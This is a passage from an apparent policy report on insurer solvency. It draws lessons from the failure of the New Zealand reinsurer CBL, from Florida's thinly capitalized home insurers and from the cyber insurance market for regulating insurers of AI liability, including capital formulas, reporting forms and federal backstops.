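New Zealand's central bank suspected the problem four years before it acted. A report it commissioned while licensing CBL in 2013 raised the possibility that the insurer's reserves were too low, and in August 2014 the bank's own actuary advised that CBL might be insolvent. The bank's lawyers thought it could not easily override the judgment of CBL's appointed actuary. Its small team also had to license about 100 insurers and deal with the aftermath of the Canterbury earthquakes.

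Trowbridge and Scholtens found that some people at the bank were also reluctant to spend much effort on policies with no connection to New Zealand. In 2015 the bank got CBL to add NZ$20 million of capital before CBL's parent listed on the stock exchange, but did not resolve the dispute over reserves. When Gibraltar's regulator asked about CBL in October 2016, the bank indicated it had no major concerns.

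Gibraltar's regulator sent the Reserve Bank of New Zealand early results from the examination of Elite in June 2017, and this time the bank acted quickly. The bank's *CBL Insurance chronology* shows that CBL's reported capital had been a poor guide to its strength. CBL reported 179% of the minimum capital in July 2017 but was below 100% by February 2018. That month it paid Alpha €25 million four days after the bank had forbidden the payment, and a court appointed interim liquidators a week later.

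The French supervisor had little authority over these insurers. The government told parliament in 2021 that a foreign insurer's home country was responsible for checking its solvency (Assemblée nationale, *Défaillances d'assureurs étrangers intervenant sur le marché français*). CBL needed no French licence to act as a reinsurer, and it argued that French reserving rules did not apply to it. French homeowners insured by Elite therefore relied on Gibraltar's supervisor, which in turn relied on New Zealand's. Trowbridge and Scholtens think the liquidation would have been much smaller if New Zealand had acted in 2014 or 2015.

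### What French homeowners could recover

Olivier Falorni, a member of the French parliament, cited industry estimates that low-cost foreign insurers had sold about 200,000 building policies. The number of unpaid claims would be lower, since most buildings never develop a serious defect. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Crise du secteur de l'assurance-construction*, France's guarantee fund covered foreign insurers' policies only if customers had bought or renewed them on or after July 1, 2018, when most of the failed insurers had already collapsed. The government refused to backdate the protection because the cost might have endangered the fund. It hoped other insurers would sell new policies to the owners who had lost their cover, for defects that had not yet appeared.

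The fund covers owners' policies but not builders' liability policies. Someone who hired a bricklayer directly and never bought an owner's policy may have only the bricklayer's insurance to rely on. If that insurer fails, the bricklayer is still liable, but a small tradesman may not be able to pay for the damage when a house's foundations fail.

### Cooperation between European supervisors

In 2016 EIOPA began setting up cooperation platforms, where home and host supervisors share information about a particular insurer, and by 2018 it had created 13. EIOPA asks the home supervisor specific questions about warning signs such as rapid growth, which makes it awkward for the supervisor to do nothing. The European Court of Auditors found that this had led to action in several cases. But FERMA, a federation of corporate risk managers, pointed out in *Solvency of European cross-border insurers back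 on the agenda* that the platforms had no power to intervene directly. EIOPA had only 20 people working on oversight.

EIOPA's 2018 opinion asks host supervisors to share information about local claims, and home supervisors to warn host supervisors when an insurer's reserves look too low. Such an exchange would have helped New Zealand, which could have asked France for its claims data in 2014. But neither the opinion nor a platform could have required New Zealand to cooperate, because it is outside the EU.

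In 2021 the European Commission described Europe's insurance guarantee schemes as a patchwork and considered requiring every country to provide a minimum level of protection. It ruled out a single EU supervisor because governments were not ready to accept one. The European Union revised Solvency II in 2025, but an insurer's home supervisor still oversees its solvency, and guarantee schemes still have no common minimum level of protection.

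### Whether a stronger mandate would have worked

One response to these failures is that the mandates were incomplete. A law that makes people buy insurance for someone else's benefit can also require the insurer to be financially strong. The professional body for British surveyors, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, already required insurers to be rated at least B+ by AM Best or BBB by Standard & Poor's, unless it granted a waiver.

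Surveyors could still find insurance under that rule. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) counted 28 insurers that covered surveyors or accountants in the UK but not solicitors, and found that 229 of 247 European insurers with a Standard & Poor's rating met the BBB standard. This suggests that a modest rating requirement need not leave a market without insurers, at least in normal times. The figures do not show that surveyors' clients were more likely to be paid, and the SRA worried that the rule could do more harm when insurance was scarce.

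A rating requirement would have excluded Quinn, Lemma and Balva unless they had obtained ratings. It might not have excluded Alpha and Elite, which the SRA's advisers thought could realistically aim for a "B" rating. Both relied on reinsurance from CBL, which had an A- rating from AM Best until February 2018, the month it went into interim liquidation. AM Best had apparently missed the same shortfall as CBL's actuaries.

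Checking CBL's reserves against the French claims pattern would have been a better test of the company than its rating. A country that makes insurance compulsory could require insurers and their reinsurers to set reserves using local claims data unless they can justify a different figure. Proposals for compulsory AI insurance could include a rating requirement but not yet a reserving requirement of this kind, because nobody has a record of AI claims comparable to the more than 30 years of building claims that French insurers have.

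## After large insurers withdraw: Florida homes and cyber risk compared

As large insurers pulled back from Florida, small and thinly capitalized insurers took over more than half of the home insurance market, and about a fifth of these small insurers failed. Large insurers also stopped covering hacking and data breaches under general business policies, but many of them began selling separate cyber policies and still lead that market. AI liability resembles both cases in some ways.

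### How small insurers took over in Florida

Hurricane Andrew bankrupted 11 insurers in 1992 and left the owners of nearly a million coastal properties unable to find insurance. Florida responded by creating an insurer of last resort, which since 2002 has been the state-run Citizens Property Insurance Corporation. Insurance customers and taxpayers cover its deficits, so the state has tried to keep it small. The state paid private insurers bonuses of up to $100 for each Citizens policy they took over.

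*When Insurers Exit* (Sastry, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2024) combines insurers' reports on each Florida county from 2009 to 2018 with the insurers' accounts and ratings and with mortgage records. Traditional insurers, those rated only by AM Best or Standard & Poor's, collected more than $3 billion in premiums in 2007 and $2.1 billion in 2018. Each year they cancelled or declined to renew about 11% of their policies, and a larger share in the counties most exposed to disasters.

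Insurers with ratings from Demotech, a small agency in Ohio, filled much of the gap. They had almost none of the market in the 1990s and more than half by 2018. They also made up over 95% of the companies that took policies from Citizens. They were much weaker than traditional insurers:

| | Demotech-rated insurers | Traditional insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Average assets | $300 million | Over $3 billion |
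| Average number of states | 3 | 27 |
| Premiums from home insurance | 70% | 25% |
| Premiums passed to reinsurers | Nearly 50% | Under 15% |
| Failed between 2009 and 2022 | 19% | 0% |

Their risk-based capital ratios were also 57% lower on average, and fewer of their reinsurers had good ratings.

Demotech-rated insurers grew partly by taking on customers whom traditional insurers had dropped, and probably partly by undercutting those insurers on price. After adjusting for risk, they charged about $38 less per $100,000 of cover, or $133 a year on a $350,000 house. The study does not show which mattered more.

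### The rating that mortgage buyers accepted

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages, require each home's insurer to have a minimum rating. Insurance Journal's *Senators Launch Probe Into Demotech's Ratings in Florida* (2025) reports that Fannie Mae began accepting Demotech's "A" rating in 1989, and Freddie Mac a year later. AM Best looked for steady capital and business in many places, while Demotech gave small insurers more credit for buying reinsurance.

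Demotech almost never gave a rating below the required minimum, so the requirement screened out very few of the insurers it rated. In a letter published by the US Senate (2025), three senators wrote that 99.7% of Demotech's ratings were "A" or higher.

Sastry and colleagues estimated how AM Best would have rated Demotech's customers. They worked out how size, capital, diversification and reinsurance affected the ratings AM Best had given insurers, then applied the result to these companies. About 67% would have fallen short of Freddie Mac's minimum and 21% short of Fannie Mae's, which is lower. Only about 10% would have passed comfortably.

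These percentages are uncertain because the model explains only about 60% of the variation in AM Best's ratings, and small Florida companies may differ from the insurers AM Best usually rates. The failures are stronger evidence that Demotech was too lenient. Demotech itself estimated that an insurer rated "A" or higher had a 2% to 10% chance of defaulting within ten years. The 19% failure rate covers 14 years. Assuming a steady pace, that is about 14% over ten years, which is still above Demotech's range.

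Magnolia, one of the insurers that failed, began business in April 2008 with an "A" rating from Demotech and took more than 100,000 policies from Citizens by the end of the year. The researchers estimate that AM Best would have given it a B-, too low for either mortgage buyer to accept. Magnolia had expected claims to cost 25% of premiums and reinsurance 38%, but the actual figures were 47% and 55%. If both are shares of the same premiums, they add up to 102%, before staff pay. Magnolia went into liquidation in April 2010.

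Mortgage lenders were more careful when they would bear the loss themselves. In counties where Hurricane Irma had exposed fragile insurers in 2017, they rejected about 2 percentage points more of the applications for loans too large to sell to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. They did not become stricter about loans they could sell.

### Demotech's reply

Demotech's president, Joe Petrelli, blames lawsuits for the failures. In a reply printed in Insurance Journal's *Demotech's Petrelli Responds to WSJ Article. Others Say it Echoes Old Concerns* (2025), he argues that law firms used online advertising to turn ordinary claims into disputes. He said the failed companies had about 3% of the market, but their share of new lawsuits over claims rose to nearly 20% in the three years before they failed. Independent auditors and actuaries had approved their accounts every year until then. Insurance Journal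 reports that Petrelli also called the Florida study incomplete and out of date.

Florida had a problem with lawsuits. In 2021 it had about 7% of the country's home insurance claims and 76% of the lawsuits over them, according to the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Property Insurance Stability Report* (2026). But people in the industry told *Insurance Journal* that the trouble was visible by 2016, five years before the main wave of insurer failures.

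The senators asked Petrelli why, if lawsuits were to blame, the failures were concentrated among companies his agency had rated. One likely answer is that a company that sells only in Florida bears the full effect of the state's lawsuits, while one that sells in 27 states can absorb them. Lawsuits may therefore explain the timing of the failures, but the particular insurers that failed may have done so because their capital was thin and undiversified.

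Demotech was also slow to act when insurers' accounts showed losses. Southern Fidelity lost $5.2 million in 2017 and $122 million in 2021, while its surplus fell from $136 million to $42 million. Demotech withdrew Southern Fidelity's rating in mid-2022, two weeks before the company became insolvent.

It is very hard to start enforcing a standard once a market depends on weak insurers. When Demotech tried to be stricter in July 2022, warning that it might downgrade up to 27 Florida insurers, the state resisted. Florida's chief financial officer called Demotech a "rogue ratings agency", and it ended up downgrading one insurer and withdrawing the ratings of two others. Like the English solicitors' regulator, Florida's officials apparently feared that a stricter standard would leave customers without cover.

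Petrelli's best defence is that small insurers had no other agency to rate them. Petrelli (2023) told a House committee that Demotech was the first agency to rate independent regional insurers. Without Demotech, more homeowners would presumably have ended up with Citizens, which, unlike the small insurers, had state backing.

The failures may also have made well-capitalized insurers less willing to sell, because guaranty funds charge them for a failed rival's claims. Abramson, Sastry and colleagues (2025) find in *Insurance Guaranty Funds* that these insurers respond by restricting what they sell in the affected states, partly to keep their own charges down.

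### Florida since the reforms

In 2022 and 2023 Florida's legislature largely ended a rule that required insurers who lost in court to pay the homeowner's lawyer but did not require homeowners who lost to pay the insurer's. Lawsuits fell by 23% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. Florida's share of the country's home insurance lawsuits fell from 73% in 2024 to 41% in 2025, according to preliminary figures.

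*Florida's property market has shifted* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that twenty new carriers have entered the market. *Florida OIR Approves Four More HO Rate Cuts as Citizens Keeps Shrinking* (Rabb, 2026) reports four price cuts averaging 7%. By March 2026 Citizens had less than 2% of standard homeowner policies.

The improvement supports Petrelli's view that lawsuits caused much of the damage. But the number of lawsuits is an imperfect measure of abuse, because a homeowner with a valid $8,000 claim may now not sue because a lawyer costs too much. Claims Journal's *Florida's Fix for Insurance Crisis Puts More Risk on Homeowners* (2026) criticizes the reforms on similar grounds.

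The reforms also haven't shown that the insurers could survive another Hurricane Andrew. In 2025 the state tested 67 insurers against sequences of past hurricanes. The costliest sequence would have caused $78.1 billion of losses, and reinsurers would have paid all but $18.4 billion. The regulator expected 61 of the insurers to recover well. Two would have fallen far below their minimum capital. The regulator was satisfied because their parent companies had enough money to support them, but a parent can refuse to add capital, as PHL Variable's owner did.

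Actual losses have been much smaller than those in the test. Three hurricanes in 2024 cost insurers about $8.2 billion in Florida, and no named storm made landfall there in 2025. KBRA, a competitor of Demotech, expected the insurers it rates to get through the 2024 storms without a noticeable loss of capital. Many of the companies are still small and heavily reinsured. *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026) argues that home insurers are still reorganizing into smaller firms that could easily fail in a large disaster.

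### How cyber risk left general policies

American insurers began removing computer losses from general liability policies in 2001, when ISO changed its standard wording so that electronic data no longer counted as tangible property. In 2014 ISO added exclusions for data breaches. That year a New York judge ruled that one of Sony's general liability insurers did not have to defend Sony against lawsuits over the theft of PlayStation customers' data.

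By then businesses could buy separate cyber policies. AIG, a large carrier, had sold one of the first in 1997, before the exclusions. Munich Re's AI cover likewise predates the 2026 AI exclusions by several years.

Property policies took longer to change. In 2017 NotPetya, malware that Western governments attributed to Russia, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, and insurers refused to pay, citing the policies' exclusion for acts of war. An appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the insurers still in the case settled in January 2024. In 2020 Lloyd's began requiring its insurers to state clearly whether each policy covered cyber losses.

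### Who holds cyber risk now

American insurers collected $7.5 billion of cyber premiums in 2025, up from $7.1 billion, according to AM Best figures in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* (2026). Much of the increase came from insurers moving business from offshore companies to American ones, whereas life insurers moved business offshore.

NAIC figures that include foreign insurers show U.S. cyber premiums falling from $9.8 billion to $9.1 billion in 2024, according to Rough Notes. Comparing that total with AM Best's $7.1 billion suggests that foreign insurers had roughly a fifth of the market. Abraham and Sharkey's figure of $16.6 billion for the United States looks too high, because it is close to Munich Re's estimate for the whole world, just over $16 billion in 2025, as given in Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite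 Softening Rates* (2026).

Chubb was the largest cyber insurer in the US market in 2025, with $629.2 million of premiums, followed by Beazley with $571 million (Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth*). Zurich would become the largest if it completed its purchase of Beazley. The top two together had only about 16% of the market, but other large groups such as AXA XL, Travelers and AIG also sell a lot of cyber cover.

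Surplus lines carriers write nearly two-thirds of cyber premiums, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium, More Third-Party Claims Hit Loss* (2026). Many of these carriers belong to the same large groups, which may just want more freedom over prices and policy wording, so surplus lines status does not in itself make a carrier weak.

Agencies and reinsurers also have a large role in the cyber market. Agencies such as Coalition and Cowbell sell policies to smaller firms, but their share is hard to find because insurers' filings list premiums under the carrier's name. By recent industry estimates, cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, much like Demotech-rated insurers in Florida. Heavy reinsurance therefore cannot explain by itself why so many of the Florida companies failed. How much capital an insurer has left if its reinsurance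 runs out or becomes too expensive also matters, as does whether it has income from other places and products.

The figures may omit some cyber risk. AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report* suggests that some large organizations are moving it into their own captives, which typically do not file this data with the NAIC.

### Why large insurers kept selling cyber cover

Large insurers could keep selling cyber cover because they limited how much they could lose. A small business might buy a $1 million policy. A large company usually has to combine policies from many insurers, each often covering no more than $5 million or $10 million. When ransomware attacks surged around 2020, insurers also reduced the limits they offered.

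Cyber insurers wrote exclusions for events that could hit many customers at once. Their policies commonly exclude failures of the power grid or the internet's basic infrastructure. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. Some insurers, including Chubb, set separate limits for widespread events.

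Suppose an insurer has sold 2,000 policies with $5 million limits, and a fault in shared software causes a full-limit loss for 30% of its customers. The insurer owes $3 billion. If each policy pays at most 10% of its limit for a widespread event, the insurer owes only $300 million, and its customers bear the other $2.7 billion. The cap helps the insurer stay solvent by leaving most of the loss with customers.

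Many cyber claims also arrive quickly. A company hit by ransomware soon knows that it cannot use its computers, and can work out the cost within months. Policies usually last a year, so an insurer that learns it has charged too little can soon raise its prices. US cyber insurance prices more than doubled in 2021.

That correction is not happening now. Claims took 53% of premiums in 2025, the highest share since the ransomware surge, Jimenez-Sanchez reports. AM Best's Christopher Graham told the publication that prices rose at once during the earlier surge but are still falling this time. They fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row. Claims by others against insured companies rose 30% in 2025, and these take longer to resolve than a company's claim for its own losses. The business is still profitable, according to Fitch figures in Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber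 insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026), but insurers have less warning than they used to and are responding more slowly.

Cyber insurers have never faced a loss on the scale of a major hurricane, so nobody knows how well their exclusions would hold up in court after such a loss.

### Solvent insurers and better security

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers that cover harm from AI will also make it safer, because cyber insurers did little to improve their customers' security. These insurers had trouble learning which safeguards worked. After a breach, for example, lawyers often discourage investigators from writing detailed reports, because a court might make the company hand them over. Insurers competing for customers also have reason to keep their questions short.

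Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favourable, crediting insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. That is a real improvement, but large software companies also promoted it, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed. The Institute for Law & AI has published a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff by an employee of AIUC, which has a business interest in the answer.

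Even if Schwarcz and Wolff are right, an insurer can pay all its claims without making its customers safer. Cyber insurers protected their capital with low limits, exclusions and higher prices, none of which required them to know which security measures worked.

### Where AI liability fits

| | Florida homes | Cyber | AI liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of prices | The state reviews them | Mostly left to insurers | Mostly left to insurers for specialist policies |
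| Who cares about the insurer's strength | Mortgage buyers, who accept a lenient rating | Companies insuring their own losses | Companies with assets to protect; start-ups much less |
| Cause of correlated losses | A hurricane in one region | Shared software or a widespread attack | A fault in a shared model |
| Time until claims are known | Usually weeks | Weeks or months for a company's own losses, longer for lawsuits | Probably years for many injuries |

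Price regulation probably made large insurers less willing to stay in Florida. Even now, an insurer that asks to raise its prices by more than 15% is referred for possible extra monitoring. But price controls cannot be the whole explanation, because Florida already had the highest average home insurance prices in the country and traditional insurers cut back most where the risk was greatest. By contrast, Lloyd's syndicates and other surplus lines carriers can set their own prices for AI cover. A strong carrier that has excluded AI could return once it thinks it can price the risk, and the AI products from HSB, Beazley and CFC suggest that some carriers already think they can.

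Whether buyers check ratings is a bigger concern. A company that buys cyber insurance for its own losses has the same reason to check the insurer as a warehouse owner buying fire insurance. A bank buying AI liability insurance will probably check too, but a start-up such as Lovable may check only what its customers' purchasing departments require. Florida's experience suggests that departments that ask for a rating should also check how often insurers with that rating fail.

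AI liability looks more like cyber risk than Florida home insurance because its losses may be correlated across regions. A national insurer can offset losses from a Florida hurricane with premiums from Ohio, but customers in both states may use the same AI model. AI insurers also have nothing comparable to the long record of storms that hurricane insurers work from. Florida's regulator, for example, can test whether hurricane insurers could withstand a repeat of a 1928 storm.

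AI liability insurers could limit their losses as cyber insurers did, by capping what they pay when one model causes many claims. When a cyber policy excludes a widespread attack, much of the uninsured loss falls on the company that bought the policy and could have read the exclusion. But if an AI liability policy excludes a fault shared by many copies of a model, and the policyholder can't pay the claims itself, the loss falls on the people the AI injured.

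Claim delay is probably the greatest disadvantage of AI liability compared with Florida home insurance. Half of Florida's property claims reach the insurer within 10 days of the damage, and insurers close half of them within 30 days. Magnolia, which underpriced its policies, failed in two years. An insurer covering AI that gives medical or financial advice may not learn of an injury until long after it sold the policy, and courts may then take years to decide who is responsible. Like the insurers of French builders, it could keep selling underpriced policies for most of a decade before it ran out of money.

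## Which safeguards worked, and which apply to AI insurers

In the earlier cases, claimants did best when someone had set aside money for them before the loss and an independent party had checked that it was there. American AI liability insurers face rules on capital, reinsurance and public reporting, but none of them measures how many of an insurer's customers depend on the same AI model.

The table sorts seven safeguards by how they performed in each case.

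| Safeguard | Absent | Evaded | Too weak | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital rules | AIG's swaps | Bank conduits; PHL Variable | Transit; ACA; CBL; failed Florida insurers | Conduits in Spain; carriers in the Vesttoo fraud |
| Collateral | European solicitors' and builders' insurers | Vesttoo | ACA | AIG's swap customers |
| Limits on single risks | AIG's swaps | None | Bond insurers | Cyber insurers, which set their own |
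| Public accounts | Life insurers' captives | Bank conduits | Transit; AIG; CBL | None |
| Ratings | Some solicitors' insurers | Conduits in Canada | AIG; ACA; CBL; failed Florida insurers | None |
| Group supervision | None | None | AIG Financial Products; PHL Variable; 777 Re | AIG's property insurers |
| Guaranty funds | French builders' liability policies | None | Transit; PHL Variable; solicitors | None |

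The table probably understates how well safeguards work, because when a rule prevents a disaster, there is no failed company to study. Spain's capital rule for conduits looks effective only in comparison with countries that had no such rule.

Capital rules, accounts and ratings all depend heavily on an insurer's own estimate of what it owes, so an insurer that underestimates its claims, as CBL did, can pass all three tests. Capital did protect policyholders in the Vesttoo fraud, where the carriers' losses were small enough to absorb. Spain's rule worked by making conduits unprofitable.

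Collateral protected AIG's customers directly. In liability insurance it protects a carrier against its reinsurer and helps claimants only indirectly.

Limits on single risks are useful only if they include everything one event could damage. Bond insurers obeyed a limit on each security but still guaranteed dozens that failed together.

### Risk-based capital and a shared model fault

American carriers compare their capital with the authorized control level, which is half the amount that the risk-based capital formula produces. The ratio determines what the state can do:

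| Capital as a share of the control level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 200% or more | Usually nothing |
| 150% to 200% | The insurer must file a plan to improve its finances |
| 100% to 150% | The regulator examines the insurer and can order changes |
| 70% to 100% | The regulator may take control |
| Below 70% | The regulator must normally take control |

A property and liability insurer with a ratio between 200% and 300% must also file a plan if its claims and expenses exceed 120% of premiums.

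The hypothetical carrier described earlier has $50 million of capital and has sold 1,000 AI policies of $1 million each. If the formula charges it $1 million for investments, $6 million for reserves and $3 million for new business, the result is √(1² + 6² + 3²), or about $6.8 million, and the control level is half that, $3.4 million. The carrier's ratio is about 1,475%, more than seven times the level at which it would have to file a plan. Yet if a model used by many of its customers had a fault, the carrier would owe about $305 million.

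The formula could account for this. It already has a separate charge for hurricanes and earthquakes, based on the loss that a carrier has a 1% chance of exceeding in a year. The shared fault in the example has a 1-in-60 chance each year, which is more than 1%, so a similar charge for AI would include it, at about $300 million. The control level would rise to about $150 million and the carrier's ratio would fall to 33%, so the state would have to take over a company that looks extremely strong under the current formula.

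Nobody could calculate an AI charge that precisely today, because the 1-in-60 chance is invented and there is no long record of model faults. But leaving out the charge treats the chance as zero, which is surely wrong. An NAIC task force is reviewing how the NAIC manages the formula and looking for gaps (NAIC, 2026), and could consider whether AI needs a separate charge.

Many states also bar a carrier from keeping more than 10% of its capital exposed to any one insured risk. The $50 million carrier could keep up to $5 million of exposure to one customer, so its $1 million policies are well within the limit. Like New York's limits on bond insurers, this rule does not cap the total exposure across policies that could all produce claims at once.

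### Surplus lines carriers and their reinsurers

Surplus lines carriers are likely to sell much of the new AI cover. *The 2025 Surplus Lines Industry* (Daleo and Wilson, 2026) puts American surplus lines premiums at $143.3 billion in 2025, more than three times the 2016 figure. General and product liability made up $63.7 billion of that, up 30% in two years. Insurers based in the United States collected about 85% of the liability premium, and Lloyd's and other foreign insurers collected the rest. So liability that leaves admitted carriers mostly stays onshore, at least until the surplus lines carriers reinsure it.

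A 2010 federal law sets the basic test for surplus lines carriers. A broker may use an American carrier if its home state has licensed it for that type of insurance and it has at least $15 million of capital, or the home state's minimum if that is higher. A regulator can make an exception for a carrier with as little as $4.5 million. A foreign carrier qualifies if it is on an NAIC list, which generally requires $50 million of capital and a trust fund in the United States.

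Like the fixed minimums of Transit's time, the $15 million test does not require more capital as a carrier sells more policies. That $15 million would pay 15 full claims on $1 million policies, whether the carrier had sold 100 of them or 2,000. The home state also applies the risk-based formula, which does require more capital as a carrier grows but does not account for the shared fault.

If a surplus lines carrier fails, there is usually no guaranty fund to pay its claimants. New Jersey has one for surplus lines, but it covers few types of policy. For cyber insurance, the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) found that admitted carriers collected 25% of premiums in 2024, American surplus lines carriers 57%, and foreign ones 18%. If AI liability premiums divide the same way, about three-quarters of them will be for policies without guaranty fund protection.

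American carriers must publish details of their reinsurance every year in Schedule F of their accounts. The schedule lists each reinsurer, the amount it owes the carrier, the collateral it has posted, and the banks behind any letters of credit. A careful buyer can therefore find out whether a carrier depends on one small foreign reinsurer.

Schedule F has two serious gaps for AI. It does not show how much of the reinsurance covers AI liability, and the amounts it lists as owed by reinsurers mainly reflect unearned premiums and losses that the carrier thinks have already happened. A reinsurer that has promised to pay $300 million after a model fault may appear in the carrier's accounts as owing almost nothing until the fault occurs. If it has made similar promises to 20 carriers, readers who searched all 20 sets of accounts still couldn't calculate the total it has promised.

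### Captives and risk retention groups

A pure captive is usually exempt from both the risk-based capital formula and public reporting. This matters most when a customer or a law accepts the captive's policy as proof of insurance.

Small AI companies could instead form a risk retention group, a liability insurer that its members own. Congress gave these groups their present form in 1986, during the shortage of liability insurance that also led to the founding of ACE and XL. Once one state has licensed a group, the group can sell to members in every other state, and those states have little power over its capital. Federal law bars risk retention groups from guaranty funds and requires their policies to warn buyers of this.

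The arrangement closely resembles the European passport, because a Vermont regulator could be responsible for a group whose members and claimants are nearly all elsewhere. As with XL, how well the members supervised their insurer would depend on whether they had assets of their own to protect.

Federal law also requires the members of a risk retention group to face similar liability risks. Two hundred companies that sell medical chatbots would satisfy that rule, and many of them would probably use the same few models. So a rule meant to keep unrelated businesses from insuring each other could concentrate AI risk. A risk retention group's accounts are public, unlike those of most captives, but some states let it count letters of credit as capital.

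### What regulators know about AI exposure

No American regulator appears to collect national figures on AI liability premiums, the total limits insurers have sold, or how many policyholders depend on each model. CSIS says no institution, including the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, has a national map of which AI risks businesses can insure.

The NAIC is developing a reporting form, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Supplement, that asks how insurers use AI in their own work, such as pricing policies or handling claims. According to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026), the minutes of an August meeting, 12 states had been testing the form since March and regulators hoped to adopt it in the autumn. Despite its name, the form would not show that an insurer had sold $2 billion of cover to companies that use the same chatbot. EIOPA's August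 2025 opinion on AI also concerned insurers' own systems.

The agenda of the NAIC's main committee on property and liability insurance includes reports from groups on cannabis, child care, terrorism and title insurance, but none on AI liability (NAIC, *Property and Casualty Insurance (C) Committee*, 2026). Its members have more urgent problems, such as liability cover for child care providers. Washington's insurance commissioner said that losses on that cover had been eight times premiums from 2020 to 2024.

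State regulators can collect data quickly when they decide to. In March 2026 they sent home insurers a detailed request on behalf of 50 jurisdictions, and by mid-August more than 700 of the roughly 880 companies covered had replied. The child care group, which commissioners first proposed in March, was discussing its own data request by the end of June.

The obvious model for reporting on AI insurance is the NAIC's cyber supplement, in which American insurers report their cyber premiums, claims, legal costs and number of policies. Since the 2024 accounts, it has separated policies that cover only cyber risk from cyber cover added to other policies, and it now gives figures by state. Anyone can use it to see which insurers are growing fast and whether claims are rising.

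Premiums can understate exposure, though. Cyber cover added to other policies made up 55% of cyber policies in 2024 but only 4% of premiums, an average of roughly $120 a policy. If insurers add AI cover to ordinary policies in the same way, they could promise billions of dollars in cover while reporting very little AI premium. Silent AI cover would have no separate premium to report. The items the NAIC lists also leave out policy limits and the outside technology customers depend on.

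*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the report by AIUC and its co-authors, asks the NAIC and Lloyd's to collect AI premiums, policy counts and claims, and separately asks Lloyd's to track AI exposure across its market. An American form should cover all four. The most useful figure would be the total limits a carrier has sold to users of each major model, before and after reinsurance. The report estimates that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a form that named a few providers and had one line for the rest would cover most of the market.

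### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory AI insurance would increase cover, but it would make claimants safer only if the insurers could pay. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a version based on the rules for nuclear power. Only developers of the most advanced models would be liable for AI catastrophes, up to a cap, even if they had been careful. Trout doubts that raising the cap much above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful.

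Making only the developer liable would help victims of a catastrophe by giving them a claim on a large company and its insurers, rather than on hundreds of start-ups with policies from thinly capitalized carriers. But the rule would not help with ordinary injuries, such as harm to one student from a tutoring chatbot. The 2024 proposal also sets no financial test for the insurer, and the same omission in an earlier case harmed the clients of English solicitors.

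In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) expects insurers to exclude AI catastrophes and the largest developers to rely on pure captives (insurers that cover only their owners), while smaller rivals go without cover or pay very high prices. If developers do not form a mutual, Trout suggests that the government could require cover and effectively force insurers to provide it through a joint underwriting company, which pools their capital for one type of risk.

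A pool of large insurers would be much safer for claimants than a new specialist carrier. American property and liability insurers had a record $1.27 trillion of capital at the end of 2025, according to the NAIC's *2025 Annual Property and Casualty and Title Insurance Industries Analysis Report*. If they committed 1% of it, the pool would have $12.7 billion. They would be cautious about committing it, because the same capital also backs homes, cars and everything else they insure.

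Trout points out that nuclear insurers priced a new risk surprisingly well. They estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. This is encouraging, but reactors change slowly and inspectors know where they all are, whereas an AI insurer may have to reprice the risk after each new model.

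None of the American AI bills that CSIS describes would require liability insurance, so none sets a solvency condition for insurers. They mostly concern audits, incident reports and licensed verifiers. The closest American example is California's requirement that companies testing driverless cars show they can pay $5 million in damages through insurance, a bond or self-insurance. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry "adequate" liability insurance, but its proposal set no financial test for insurers. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022 and formally withdrew the directive in July 2025.

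### A federal backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop, under which the federal government would pay for AI losses too large for the insurance industry to cover. This could strengthen insurers or reward weak ones, depending on whether insurers or the government paid first.

Under the American terrorism insurance programme, created after the attacks of 2001, an insurer pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines covered. The government then pays 80% of the rest. Suppose those terms applied to the carrier with $50 million of capital, which collects $10 million in premiums and owes $305 million after a model fault:

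1. The carrier pays the first $2 million.
2. It pays a fifth of the remaining $303 million, or about $61 million.
3. The government pays about $242 million.

The carrier owes a total of $63 million and has $60 million, so its claimants would collect almost everything. But it would have almost survived a loss five times its resources, and a rival with $295 million of capital would have gained very little from holding so much.

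Both CSIS and the AIUC report prefer the American nuclear system, in which insurers provide about $500 million of cover, the nuclear industry collectively pays up to about $13 billion more, and the government backs both. An AI version would presumably make developers pay heavily before taxpayers did, giving them a reason to prevent accidents.

That design has the opposite problem for small carriers. If the industry layer began at $500 million, the $50 million carrier would get no help, because its whole loss would fall below that threshold. Such a backstop therefore needs a separate rule requiring carriers to be able to pay their own share. It also needs a clear definition of an AI catastrophe, or insurers and the government could spend years in court over who owes what.

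If insurers expected the government to pay for the worst losses, they could hold less capital and sell more cover before any catastrophe occurred. Sachsen's state backing similarly helped it guarantee a conduit that it could not afford to rescue. CSIS overlooks this risk when it argues that a backstop would cost nothing without a catastrophe.

### Incident data and clearer policies

CSIS also recommends an AI incident database at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies would report most incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, but they would have to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Even Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will make AI safer, want regulators to require standard incident data.

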